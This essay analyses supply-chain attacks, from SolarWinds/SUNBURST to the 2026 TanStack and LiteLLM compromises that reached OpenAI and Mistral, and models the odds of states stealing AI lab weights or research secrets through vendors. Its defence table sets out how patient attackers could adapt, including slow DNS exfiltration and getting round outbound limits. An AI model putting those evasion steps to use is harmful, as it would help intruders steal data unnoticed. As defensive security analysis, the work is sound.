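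In May 2026, hackers reached OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI through TanStack, a collection of open-source packages for building web applications. Both companies used TanStack, and the attackers had tampered with dozens of its packages, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* ("Hackers broke into two major AI developers and stole their code", 2026).

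At Mistral, the attack compromised one developer's device and then, briefly, the company's development tools. A criminal group called TeamPCP took about 5 gigabytes and offered nearly 450 code repositories for sale at $25,000, threatening to publish them if nobody paid. The group claimed the code dealt with training, fine-tuning and testing models. Mistral said the data did not come from its core repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, user data or research environments.

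The seller and Mistral both had reasons to distort the truth. Sellers talk up their goods, and companies play down break-ins, as the SEC found Mimecast and others had done. The price fits Mistral's account somewhat better, since $25,000 is only about $56 per repository. But stolen code also sells cheaply because few buyers will risk using it, so the price is weak evidence of what the code was worth to a foreign state.

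The attackers also got into two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI said they had access to a limited set of internal source code repositories. The attackers obtained credentials for some repositories, but CNews reports no later attack that used those credentials.

A lab is also a trusted vendor, with far more users than Orion had. OpenAI replaced the affected certificates and told Mac users to update its desktop apps, because older versions would stop updating or launching. This suggests that some of the certificates identified OpenAI as the maker of its apps. Anyone with a working copy of such a certificate and its private key could have passed off a malicious program as OpenAI's.

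The incident supports the second premise well, because a package with no particular connection to AI gave criminals a way into two AI companies. It is weaker evidence about the most valuable assets, because CNews mentions no stolen model weights at either company.

### LiteLLM's forty minutes

Two months earlier, in March 2026, TeamPCP had broken into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that organisations use to connect their applications to AI models. The group published malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get Python packages, and these were available for about 40 minutes.

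The security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations, including Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. CloudSEK also found that the attack had potentially exposed 434,000 *pipelines*, the automated sequences that build, test and release software. Pipelines often fetch the newest version of a package without anyone checking it, which is how the attack could affect so many in such a short time.

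CloudSEK called this the biggest supply chain attack ever. It exposed far fewer organisations than SolarWinds, which exposed up to 18,000 customers, so the claim must depend on another measure, perhaps the pipelines. CloudSEK also stressed that exposure does not prove that anyone compromised these organisations.

That caveat needs care, though, because the two attacks selected victims at different stages. SUNBURST sent back little more than a name, and its operators chose their victims before taking anything of value. LiteLLM's malicious versions were built to collect credentials, including cloud keys, server logins and keys for AI models. An organisation that ran one may therefore have lost its keys before anyone chose it as a target. Selection happens afterwards, when someone decides which of the stolen keys to use.

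Removing LiteLLM does not cancel a copied key. Business Standard quotes CloudSEK's warning that such credentials can stay usable "for weeks or months" unless their owner replaces them. The attackers may have benefited from this, because the break-in at LiteLLM appears to have begun with credentials stolen through Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. If so, they moved from a security tool to an AI tool and then to its users, much as the SVR moved from SolarWinds to Mimecast and then to Mimecast's customers.

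ITPro names no leading AI lab among the exposed organisations, unless one counts Nvidia, which trains models as well as making chips. The article names only a few of the 2,500, so this is little evidence that the labs escaped.

### Picking out the lab

The operators pursued about 0.5% of SolarWinds' exposed customers, but this rate is almost no guide to a lab's risk, because labs are so rare among a supplier's customers. Suppose that five of the 18,000 exposed customers had been frontier labs. If the operators had pursued 90 organisations and none of the labs, the rate would have been 0.50%. If they had also pursued all five labs, it would have been 95 out of 18,000, or 0.53%, even though each lab's chance of being pursued would have risen from zero to certainty.

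A lab can learn more from the rule that attackers should pursue a victim when *V* > *L* + *q* × *A*. With the invented numbers used earlier, the right-hand side was 510 for a security company early in the campaign and 160 late in it. A lab with alert security staff might be about as dangerous to enter. If so, the attackers should pursue it immediately if its secrets are worth 2,000 to them, but wait until they have finished with most of their other victims if the secrets are worth 400. They would leave the lab alone throughout only if its secrets were worth less than 160.

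The value of stolen model weights and training methods depends on the state. A country with its own AI industry and plenty of computing power could use both. A country that cannot train large models has less use for the methods, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it might sell them to someone who can.

The attackers also have to recognise the lab. The SolarWinds operators had to work from internal network names, and Security Affairs published a long list of names that researchers had decoded from SUNBURST's lookups. The owner is obvious from some names, such as nvidia.com and amr.corp.intel, but most readers could not identify the owner from others, such as "isi" and "csqsxh".

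Neither Nvidia nor Intel is among the 23 second-stage names that Netresec found. The DNS records behind that list are incomplete, so the operators may still have selected them. If they didn't, they passed over two of the world's best-known chip companies after seeing their names. A company that looks like an obvious target to an outsider may not have been one for the SVR in 2020. The same could be true of a lab today, because even if some state values it highly, the state that has compromised its supplier may not.

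An attacker should be able to recognize a lab more easily at most of the suppliers in the table. A cloud provider or an evaluator knows its customers by name, and credentials from a build server often come with project names and email addresses that identify the company. The third premise is therefore the safest of the four, if it means only that the attacker *can* identify the lab.

### Whether the lab would notice

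SUNBURST had been on customers' servers for up to nine months when FireEye discovered it. The hacking group UNC6508 also went undetected for more than a year, according to Hiru News. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that the group ran an AI model on its victims' cloud machines, where companies that sell access to AI models could not monitor the group's prompts.

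Other compromises were discovered much faster. LiteLLM's malicious versions were removed within an hour, and ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on the first day. But in both cases the attackers made little effort to hide, and they had obtained credentials before anyone responded.

FireEye is probably the best comparison for a lab, since it had skilled defenders and knew that states were interested in it. It still lost some of its testing tools before it detected the intruders. A lab with equally good staff might also detect an intruder too late to prevent a theft.

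Whether defenders catch an intruder in time depends on how long the theft takes, so the same defenses can protect a lab's model weights much better than its documents. Suppose that an intruder inside a lab has a 1% chance of being discovered each day. If he needs three days to find and copy a valuable document, he succeeds 97% of the time, but if he needs 120 days to reach the weights and get them out, he succeeds only 30% of the time.

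The fourth premise is therefore too simple as it stands. It is probably true for many research secrets and doubtful for weights.

### Large files and small ones

Labs rarely publish the size of their best models, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. That is 400 times what TeamPCP took from Mistral and almost 90 times the 23 gigabytes that the SolarWinds operators are known to have transferred from Unisys.

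A model's weights can be stolen despite their size. Sending 2 terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, would take about 44 hours. Thieves could also store each weight less precisely, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. The difficulty is moving that much data out of a closely watched part of the network without anyone questioning it.

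A research secret may be only a few pages of text. Each of SUNBURST's DNS lookups could carry about 14 characters. At one lookup per second, sending a 50,000-character document would take about 3,600 lookups, or an hour, while sending 2 terabytes of model weights would take about 4,500 years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that insights lack a natural "size defense". The attention mechanism, the idea behthe transformer design used in modern language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Weights can stay on a few guarded machines, whereas research secrets are in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. An intruder in a lab's email or chat service could learn what the lab had discovered that month without getting near the weights.

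The RAND study also mentions larger secrets, such as training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code, which are harder to understand than to copy. A thief who finds a short description of a method still has to distinguish it from the many ideas that labs try and that fail. Stealing weights may also expose research secrets, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

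### Cheaper ways to get the same things

A state does not need to compromise a supplier if it can phish or recruit an employee. The 20 experts consulted for the RAND study consistently put human sources at the top of their concerns. These include bribed staff, job applicants sent by a foreign service, and honest researchers who say too much at a conference. The SVR's record after SolarWinds also supports this, since its hackers mostly guessed passwords and sent phishing emails.

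The same experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs, because so much AI development depends on open-source packages. Their ratings are judgements rather than counts of incidents, but they suggest that poisoning a package takes little effort compared with spending more than a year inside a company like SolarWinds.

States can get some of what they want without a break-in. In *distillation*, a developer asks somebody else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that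 the companies extracted billions of *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models work with, through millions of requests. Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts against its models, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Distillation lowers *V* in the rule, because a government whose companies can copy much of a model's ability has less reason to risk stealing the weights. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, and it transfers their abilities imperfectly. It would not reveal an unreleased model or the lab's plans for the next one. The advisory therefore weakens the argument that states will steal the weights of released models more than it weakens the argument that they will steal research.

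Distillation may also depend on suppliers indirectly. The Chinese companies bought access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. Business Standard reports that thieves also resell stolen AI keys through transfer stations, and LiteLLM's malicious versions collected keys of this kind. A key stolen from a hospital's build server could in principle help a rival developer copy a lab's model, though no public account traces a single key along the whole route. The break-in would be at a customer of the lab, where the lab's security staff could not see it.

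### Criminals who announce themselves

The group behind the attack on LiteLLM and the sale of Mistral's code, TeamPCP, is criminal. Criminals also committed the other recent thefts of models that Google describes. One gang took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both, according to SiliconANGLE. Another took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, according to ITmedia.

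These cases are poor evidence that states want what labs have, but they better support the second premise. They show that an intruder can get into an AI developer through a compromised software package, and that a thief can steal a whole model, at least a small one. An intelligence service could use the same access.

The public record also exaggerates the criminals' share, because extortionists publicize their thefts. A spy who copied the same 450 repositories would have kept quiet, and Mistral might have had much less reason to look for him. A criminal theft could also turn into an espionage operation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals, and a buyer could be working for a state.

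### No public case of stolen weights

There is no public case of a state taking a frontier lab's weights through a vendor. This is the most serious objection, because the argument is about the organisations for which direct evidence is missing.

The lack of public reports is weaker evidence that no model weights have been stolen if a theft would take a long time to discover. If thieves stayed hidden for as long as the SolarWinds intruders did, a theft of weights in 2026 would still be secret. A state that had stolen a model could run it on its own computers for analysis or hacking without ever releasing it.

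Suppose a theft has a 50% chance of becoming public within two years. If someone initially saw a 10% chance that a state had already taken a lab's weights through a vendor, two years of silence would lower that estimate to about 5%, which is still a risk that a lab could not sensibly ignore. If a theft has only a 20% chance of becoming public in that time, the estimate falls to about 8%.

The absence of known thefts is weaker evidence that none occurred for research secrets than for model weights. A lab whose weights were stolen might recognise its model's behaviour in someone else's product. If a rival adopts a secret method, the lab usually can't tell whether the rival stole it, hired someone who knew it or thought of it independently.

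### Putting numbers on the argument

To see how the premises combine, suppose that a lab has 50 trusted vendors, and that each year a state has a 0.2% chance of secretly breaking into any one of them. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. The next table continues from there. It takes the 44% chance of pursuit that an obvious intelligence target had in an earlier example, and the chances of escaping notice from the example of the intruder inside a lab. All the numbers are invented:

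| Step | Research secrets | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A state breaks into at least one vendor this year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| It pursues the lab | 44% | 44% |
| The vendor's access leads to what it wants | 50% | 10% |
| The lab doesn't notice in time | 97% | 30% |
| All four happen | 2.0% | 0.13% |

Under these assumptions, the lab is about 16 times as likely to lose research secrets this way as to lose its weights. A lab could still reasonably worry more about the weights if it thinks losing them would do more than 16 times the harm. Someone who used the 0.5% average in the second row would put the risk to research secrets at about 0.02% a year, which is too low by a factor of almost 90.

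The lab has little influence over the second row, because a foreign government decides how much it wants the lab's work. The other rows depend partly on the lab's own choices, beginning with how many vendors it trusts. Trusting 25 vendors instead of 50 would lower the first figure from 9.5% to 4.9%.

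## Which defences would have broken the operation

To read one customer's mail, the operators had to get into SolarWinds, tamper with the build, deliver the update, hear from the backdoor, pick the customer, obtain its logins and copy the data out. A defence had to stop only one of these steps to protect that customer. The table rates the main defences against the operation as it ran in 2020:

| Step | Defence | Would it have worked? | Main cost | How a patient opponent could adapt |
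|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the vendor | Second proof of identity at login | Unknown | Inconvenience for staff | Use an unknown software flaw |
| Build tampering | Separate builds, compared with one another | Very probably | Making builds repeatable, extra machines | Get into every build environment, or change the source code |
| Build tampering | Signed record of how the software was made | Not by itself | Engineering work | Tamper inside the recorded build |
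| Delivery | Signature check | No | Almost none | No need |
| Delivery | List of components | No | Keeping the list current | No need |
| Delivery | Waiting a week before updating | No | Known flaws stay open longer | Keep the backdoor quiet for longer |
| Reporting in | Blocking the Orion server's outbound traffic | Yes, and it did for some customers | Firewall rules to maintain | Use an address that the customer allows |
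| Selection | Internal network name that doesn't identify the owner | Perhaps, for some customers | High for an existing network | Identify the owner by internet address |
| Forged logins | Fewer privileges for Orion | Partly | Orion can do less | Steal logins elsewhere in the network |
| Forged logins | Login-signing key that nobody can copy | Partly | Special hardware | Use other stolen credentials |
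| Removal of data | Limits on outbound volume | Hardly, for email | False alarms | Send data slowly |

The first row is uncertain because nobody knows how the intruders got into SolarWinds. Multi-factor authentication would have helped if they guessed a password, and might have helped if they tricked an employee, but not if they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. A vendor should probably assume that a state willing to spend a year on an operation will get in somehow.

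### Building the same product more than once

SUNSPOT swapped a source file on a build server while the server was building Orion. If SolarWinds had also built the same source code on a clean server and compared the two builds, they would have differed because only one contained the backdoor.

SolarWinds adopted this approach after the attack. In May 2021 it said it was building its software in three separate environments, each with its own user credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to repeat the attack in all three.

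The protection depends on how separate the build environments are. Suppose an intruder has a 50% chance of getting into any one of them unnoticed. If the chances are independent, he gets into all three 12.5% of the time. If one administrator's laptop gives access to all three, he succeeds 50% of the time and the extra builds add no protection.

It is also unclear how many full builds SolarWinds compares. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a standard environment that records and signs every build step, a validation environment that has no internet connection and is open to only a few engineers, and a security environment that runs scans and checks. Only the first two seem to build the product. Two builds are enough to reveal a difference, but a scan is a poor substitute for a third build because scanners mostly look for known problems.

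The new system also creates build machines on demand and destroys them after each task. SUNSPOT started with its server and ran until an Orion build began, so it could not have remained on such a machine between builds. The intruders could have responded by tampering with the template for new machines.

These descriptions all come from SolarWinds itself. In a post on its customer forum, the company acknowledged that its build process was more mature for some products than for others.

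### Why two honest builds often differ

The comparison works only if two untampered builds give identical files, and usually they don't. Cox (2025), in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, explains that the current time, the machine's name or the name of a temporary folder can easily end up in the finished file. In a *reproducible build*, developers have removed all these differences, so the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. The Go programming language, whose development Cox led, now builds identically on Windows, Mac and Linux.

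*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) proposed the method as a countermeasure a few months after the SolarWinds attack became public. The underlying worry dates back to at least 1974, when a security review for the US Air Force, cited by Cox, noted that an intruder might best hide a change by making it in compiled code and leaving the source code alone.

Customers benefit only if someone independent repeats the build. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that very few such verifiers exist, and that package managers and app stores would also have to act on their findings by warning users or blocking the file. Orion's customers don't have the source code, so they would have to rely on SolarWinds or on an outside firm that SolarWinds allows to see it.

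*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a paper on software for robots, considers requiring signatures from two of three parties: SolarWinds, an outside firm that vouches for the build, and the customer. It argues that the intruders would then have had to compromise at least two build processes at once. That is true only if the signers build the software separately.

An attacker who can't tamper with builds can still tamper with the source code, and every build will then include the change. In March 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in xz, a compression package used in many Linux systems, after an attacker had taken control of the project. Cox reports that the lines that triggered the backdoor were in the source package the project distributed but not in its repository. Anyone who rebuilt xz from that package would have reproduced the backdoor.

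Comparing builds would still have made the SolarWinds intruders' work harder, because they would have had to change the code in the source repository, which SUNSPOT let them avoid.

### What a signed record shows

*Provenance* is a signed record of which source code went into a piece of software, which system built it and what the build produced. Two schemes for producing such records are SLSA, a set of security levels for software production, and in-toto, a framework for signing each step.

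A provenance record would not by itself have revealed SUNBURST. It would have named the right repository and build server, and it would have contained the correct hash of the tampered file, because the server had produced that file.

SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists SolarWinds among its examples, but claims only that its higher levels would make it harder for an attacker to forge the build record and stay on the build platform. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a trusted control system at level 2 generates everything in the record, except that the hash of the finished file may come from the build machine, which an intruder may control. Level 3 hardens this arrangement against determined attackers.

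Provenance checks are better at exposing a file that never went through the proper build. Someone attacked the software company Codecov by using leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where users downloaded the genuine one. Checking the file's provenance would have shown that it hadn't come from the expected source code.

### Why a component list would have missed SUNBURST

A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists the components in a program. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (Özkan, Zou and Singelée, 2024) opens with the SolarWinds attack as a sign that organisations need to know what their software depends on. But SUNBURST was inside one of Orion's own files, not a component from another supplier, so an accurate SBOM would have shown Orion's usual components under their usual names.

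Scanning the list wouldn't have helped either. Scanners check the listed components against a database of known flaws, and the database couldn't have included the backdoor before December 2020 because nobody had identified it.

The list itself can also be wrong. Özkan and colleagues found that malicious insiders can secretly alter it while it is being generated. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) argues that only reproducible builds let outsiders validate such a list.

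Component lists are useful after someone has found a problem. When researchers discovered a serious flaw in the logging component Log4j in 2021, most companies took weeks or months to find and update the programs that contained it, according to Cox. Orion was a simpler case, because a customer only had to know which servers ran it and which version each one had.

### Cutting Orion off from the internet

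Blocking outbound traffic has the best evidence of any customer defence, because it worked for some customers. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". It had seen networks where such a firewall stopped the backdoor's connection attempts and the operators got no further. SolarWinds had said in May 2021 that the backdoor could not have affected servers without internet access.

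Most customers would have lost little functionality by restricting their Orion servers' internet access. According to Wyden, SolarWinds' chief executive had told his office that the servers did not need to contact unknown machines on the internet and gained only limited functionality from contacting solarwinds.com. The NSA and NIST already advised organisations to allow only the traffic they needed.

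A complete block has to include DNS, because an organisation's own DNS server may otherwise pass on SUNBURST's first reports. With only DNS left open, the operators could have selected the customer, but the backdoor could not have reached the second command server for detailed orders.

A patient opponent could put the orders in the DNS replies instead, but this would be slow. Each address SUNBURST received was four bytes long, so sending a one-megabyte program would take 250,000 lookups. That would take about three days at one lookup per second, which would be very conspicuous, or more than 28 years at one per hour. Other kinds of DNS reply can carry more data but may also attract more attention.

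Attackers could also use an address that the customer allows. If customers had let Orion contact only solarwinds.com, the intruders might have relayed their commands through SolarWinds' own servers, though they would have risked detection by the company.

CISA warned that some agencies might be unable to block all outgoing connections, and thought it impractical to impose specific settings on every agency. SC Magazine reports that security professionals objected to the sprawl of firewall policies that organisations would need. This is a good objection to restricting every server at once, but a weak one to restricting a single monitoring server that holds logins for much of the network. A more serious limitation is that blocking Orion's traffic would not have protected victims that the operators reached without Orion.

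### Blocklists and alerts

Blocking only known malicious addresses would have failed. DomainTools' *Change in Perspective on the Utility of SUNBURST-Related Network Indicators* (2021) lists 29 domains linked to the campaign. It explains that the later command servers were probably specific to each victim, so one victim's list was of little use to another. Several second-stage servers were also hosted in Amazon's cloud, which many organisations can't block.

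Distrusting newly registered domains would not have worked either. Every backdoor first contacted avsvmcloud, a domain registered in July 2018, some 20 months before the earliest known backdoored file. Another of the operators' domains dated from 2001. DomainTools thinks the operators may have re-registered lapsed domains, taken over existing ones or kept a stockpile.

DomainTools recommends an alert when an important server, such as the one running Orion, contacts an unfamiliar outside address. Setting the same alert for every machine on the network would produce more false alarms than staff could handle. Even limiting it to important servers requires the organisation to know which servers those are and to separate them from the rest.

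CISA told Wyden that it knew of no agency or company with a working system for spotting unusual network behaviour that would have caught this operation. DomainTools was more hopeful, and has an interest in being so because it sells data for improving alerts about such behaviour, but it also described its scenario as theoretical. The two positions are compatible, since a defence can be feasible even if nobody has deployed it.

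An alert also needs someone to interpret it correctly, as the blocked download at Palo Alto Networks shows.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

A customer that can't cut Orion off can restrict it to reading status reports. An intruder then gets few useful logins, but administrators can no longer change settings through Orion. It is hard to tell how much this would have helped in 2020. CISA had long advised agencies to divide up their internal networks, which also makes it harder for intruders to move around, but it had no data on how many had done so.

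Protecting the keys that sign logins matters more, because the operators used forged logins to reach mailboxes. An organisation can keep its key in a *hardware security module*, a device that signs logins without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the login server can still use the device to sign forged logins, but he can't forge them on his own computer, so he can't make new ones once defenders remove him from the network.

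Alternatively, the organisation can let the cloud service check passwords, which leaves no key on the organisation's machines to steal. The organisation then has to trust the cloud provider more. Neither measure would have stopped the operators from using stolen passwords or from registering a second phone to an employee's account, as they did at FireEye.

Limits on outbound volume do little to stop a spy who wants documents. The known transfers from Unisys totalled at least 23 gigabytes in about a year, an average of about 63 megabytes a day, which is easy to miss in a large company's traffic. Much of the email the operators wanted was in Microsoft's cloud, so they could copy it without going through the victim's firewall.

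The same limits could protect a frontier lab's weights quite well, though not its research secrets. At 63 megabytes a day, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take 87 years. If the lab let the machines holding the weights send out at most 1 gigabyte a day, the theft would still take about five and a half years, or 500 days if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

A cloud provider that owns the lab's machines, or an intruder inside that provider, may be able to copy data over the provider's own network, where the lab's limit doesn't apply. The lab can ask for equivalent limits in its contract, but it can't easily check that the provider enforces them.

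### Waiting before installing an update

A customer that waited nine months to install Orion's spring 2020 update would have avoided the backdoor, but would also have gone without the update's security fixes during that time.

Many programmers now deliberately wait before updating, though usually only for days. In July 2025 GitHub added a *cooldown* to Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates for the packages a project uses. The cooldown holds back each new version for a set time. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects with Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted the cooldown by the end of April 2026. Most chose a seven-day delay, and security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions with a known reason. The study did not measure whether the delay prevented any attacks.

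Some evidence supports waiting a week before installing a new release. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, so they would not have reached anyone who waited a day.

But waiting a week would have made no difference with SUNBURST, which went undiscovered for almost nine months. Woodruff could examine only attacks that somebody had found, and attackers who steal credentials from everyone at once are much easier to find than spies. SUNBURST already stayed inactive until its file was 12 days old. If every customer had waited a month, its makers could have set it to stay inactive for two months.

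*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the update first and suffer the consequences. This is partly right, since it took a victim to find the SolarWinds backdoor, but security companies can also examine new packages without waiting for a victim.

Delaying updates also leaves known flaws unpatched. *YUL* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, warns that outdated packages expose a project to flaws that attackers already exploit, and Cox wants companies to be able to release a patched version within hours or days. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found that keeping the packages a project uses directly at a set version is ineffective, and possibly harmful, if those packages depend on many others. The paper explores having a few core projects check updates for everyone.

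If a tampered update and an exploited flaw would do equal harm, a delay is worthwhile when

*t* × *s* > *n* × *r* × *d*

where *t* is the yearly chance of receiving a tampered update, *s* is the share of tampered updates that somebody exposes during the delay, *n* is the number of urgent security fixes per year, *r* is the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw that has a fix, and *d* is the delay in days. The numbers in the table are invented:

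| Software | *t* | *s* | *n* | *r* | *d* | Risk avoided | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product like Orion | 1% | 5% | 2 | 0.05% | 7 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| All open-source packages in a project | 10% | 80% | 20 | 0.02% | 7 | 8% | 2.8% |

With these numbers, a week's delay makes sense for the packages but not for the commercial product, because attackers who tamper with such a product are likely to be patient. Exempting urgent fixes would remove most of the risk that the delay adds. An attacker might then label a tampered update as urgent, so somebody would have to check that the flaw it supposedly fixes is real.

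### Asking vendors to vouch for themselves

The US government responded partly by asking software companies for written assurances. After an executive order of May 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told federal agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices from a NIST framework. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the standard form for these statements as a response to SolarWinds and smaller attacks.

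In January 2025 another executive order (Federal Register, 2025) planned to have vendors submit evidence along with their statements. An order of June 2025 cut back that plan, and *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces the government's move away from such requirements.

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement for statements. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and told agencies to set requirements to match their own risks. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and may still use the form or ask vendors for a component list.

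In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. He argues that any company with a mature security programme could easily meet the requirement, since it only had to state that it followed the practices. He would prefer a single set of rules to a different one from each agency, because vendors will now spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

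Lipner is probably right that the statements were cheap to make, but this is also their weakness. SolarWinds did not know about SUNSPOT in the spring of 2020, so it could have honestly described its practices while shipping the backdoor. The requirement would have helped only if it had already led the company to protect its build servers better. Herr and colleagues had already doubted in 2021 that "vague new secure development standards" would work. The abandoned plan to collect evidence was more promising, because an agency could have asked for the results of independent builds. Under Vought's policy, agencies may ask for such results but don't have to. Letting each agency choose its own rules is no better proven than the form was.

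In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), the parties told the court in July 2025 they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November 2025 they filed for dismissal with prejudice, which prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again.

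The SEC gave almost no explanation for seeking to dismiss its case against SolarWinds. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the agency did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The dismissal therefore doesn't establish whether SolarWinds misled anyone. Oddly, the case against the vendor that shipped the backdoor ended without a penalty, although the SEC had penalised four technology companies in 2024 for how they had described their own break-ins.
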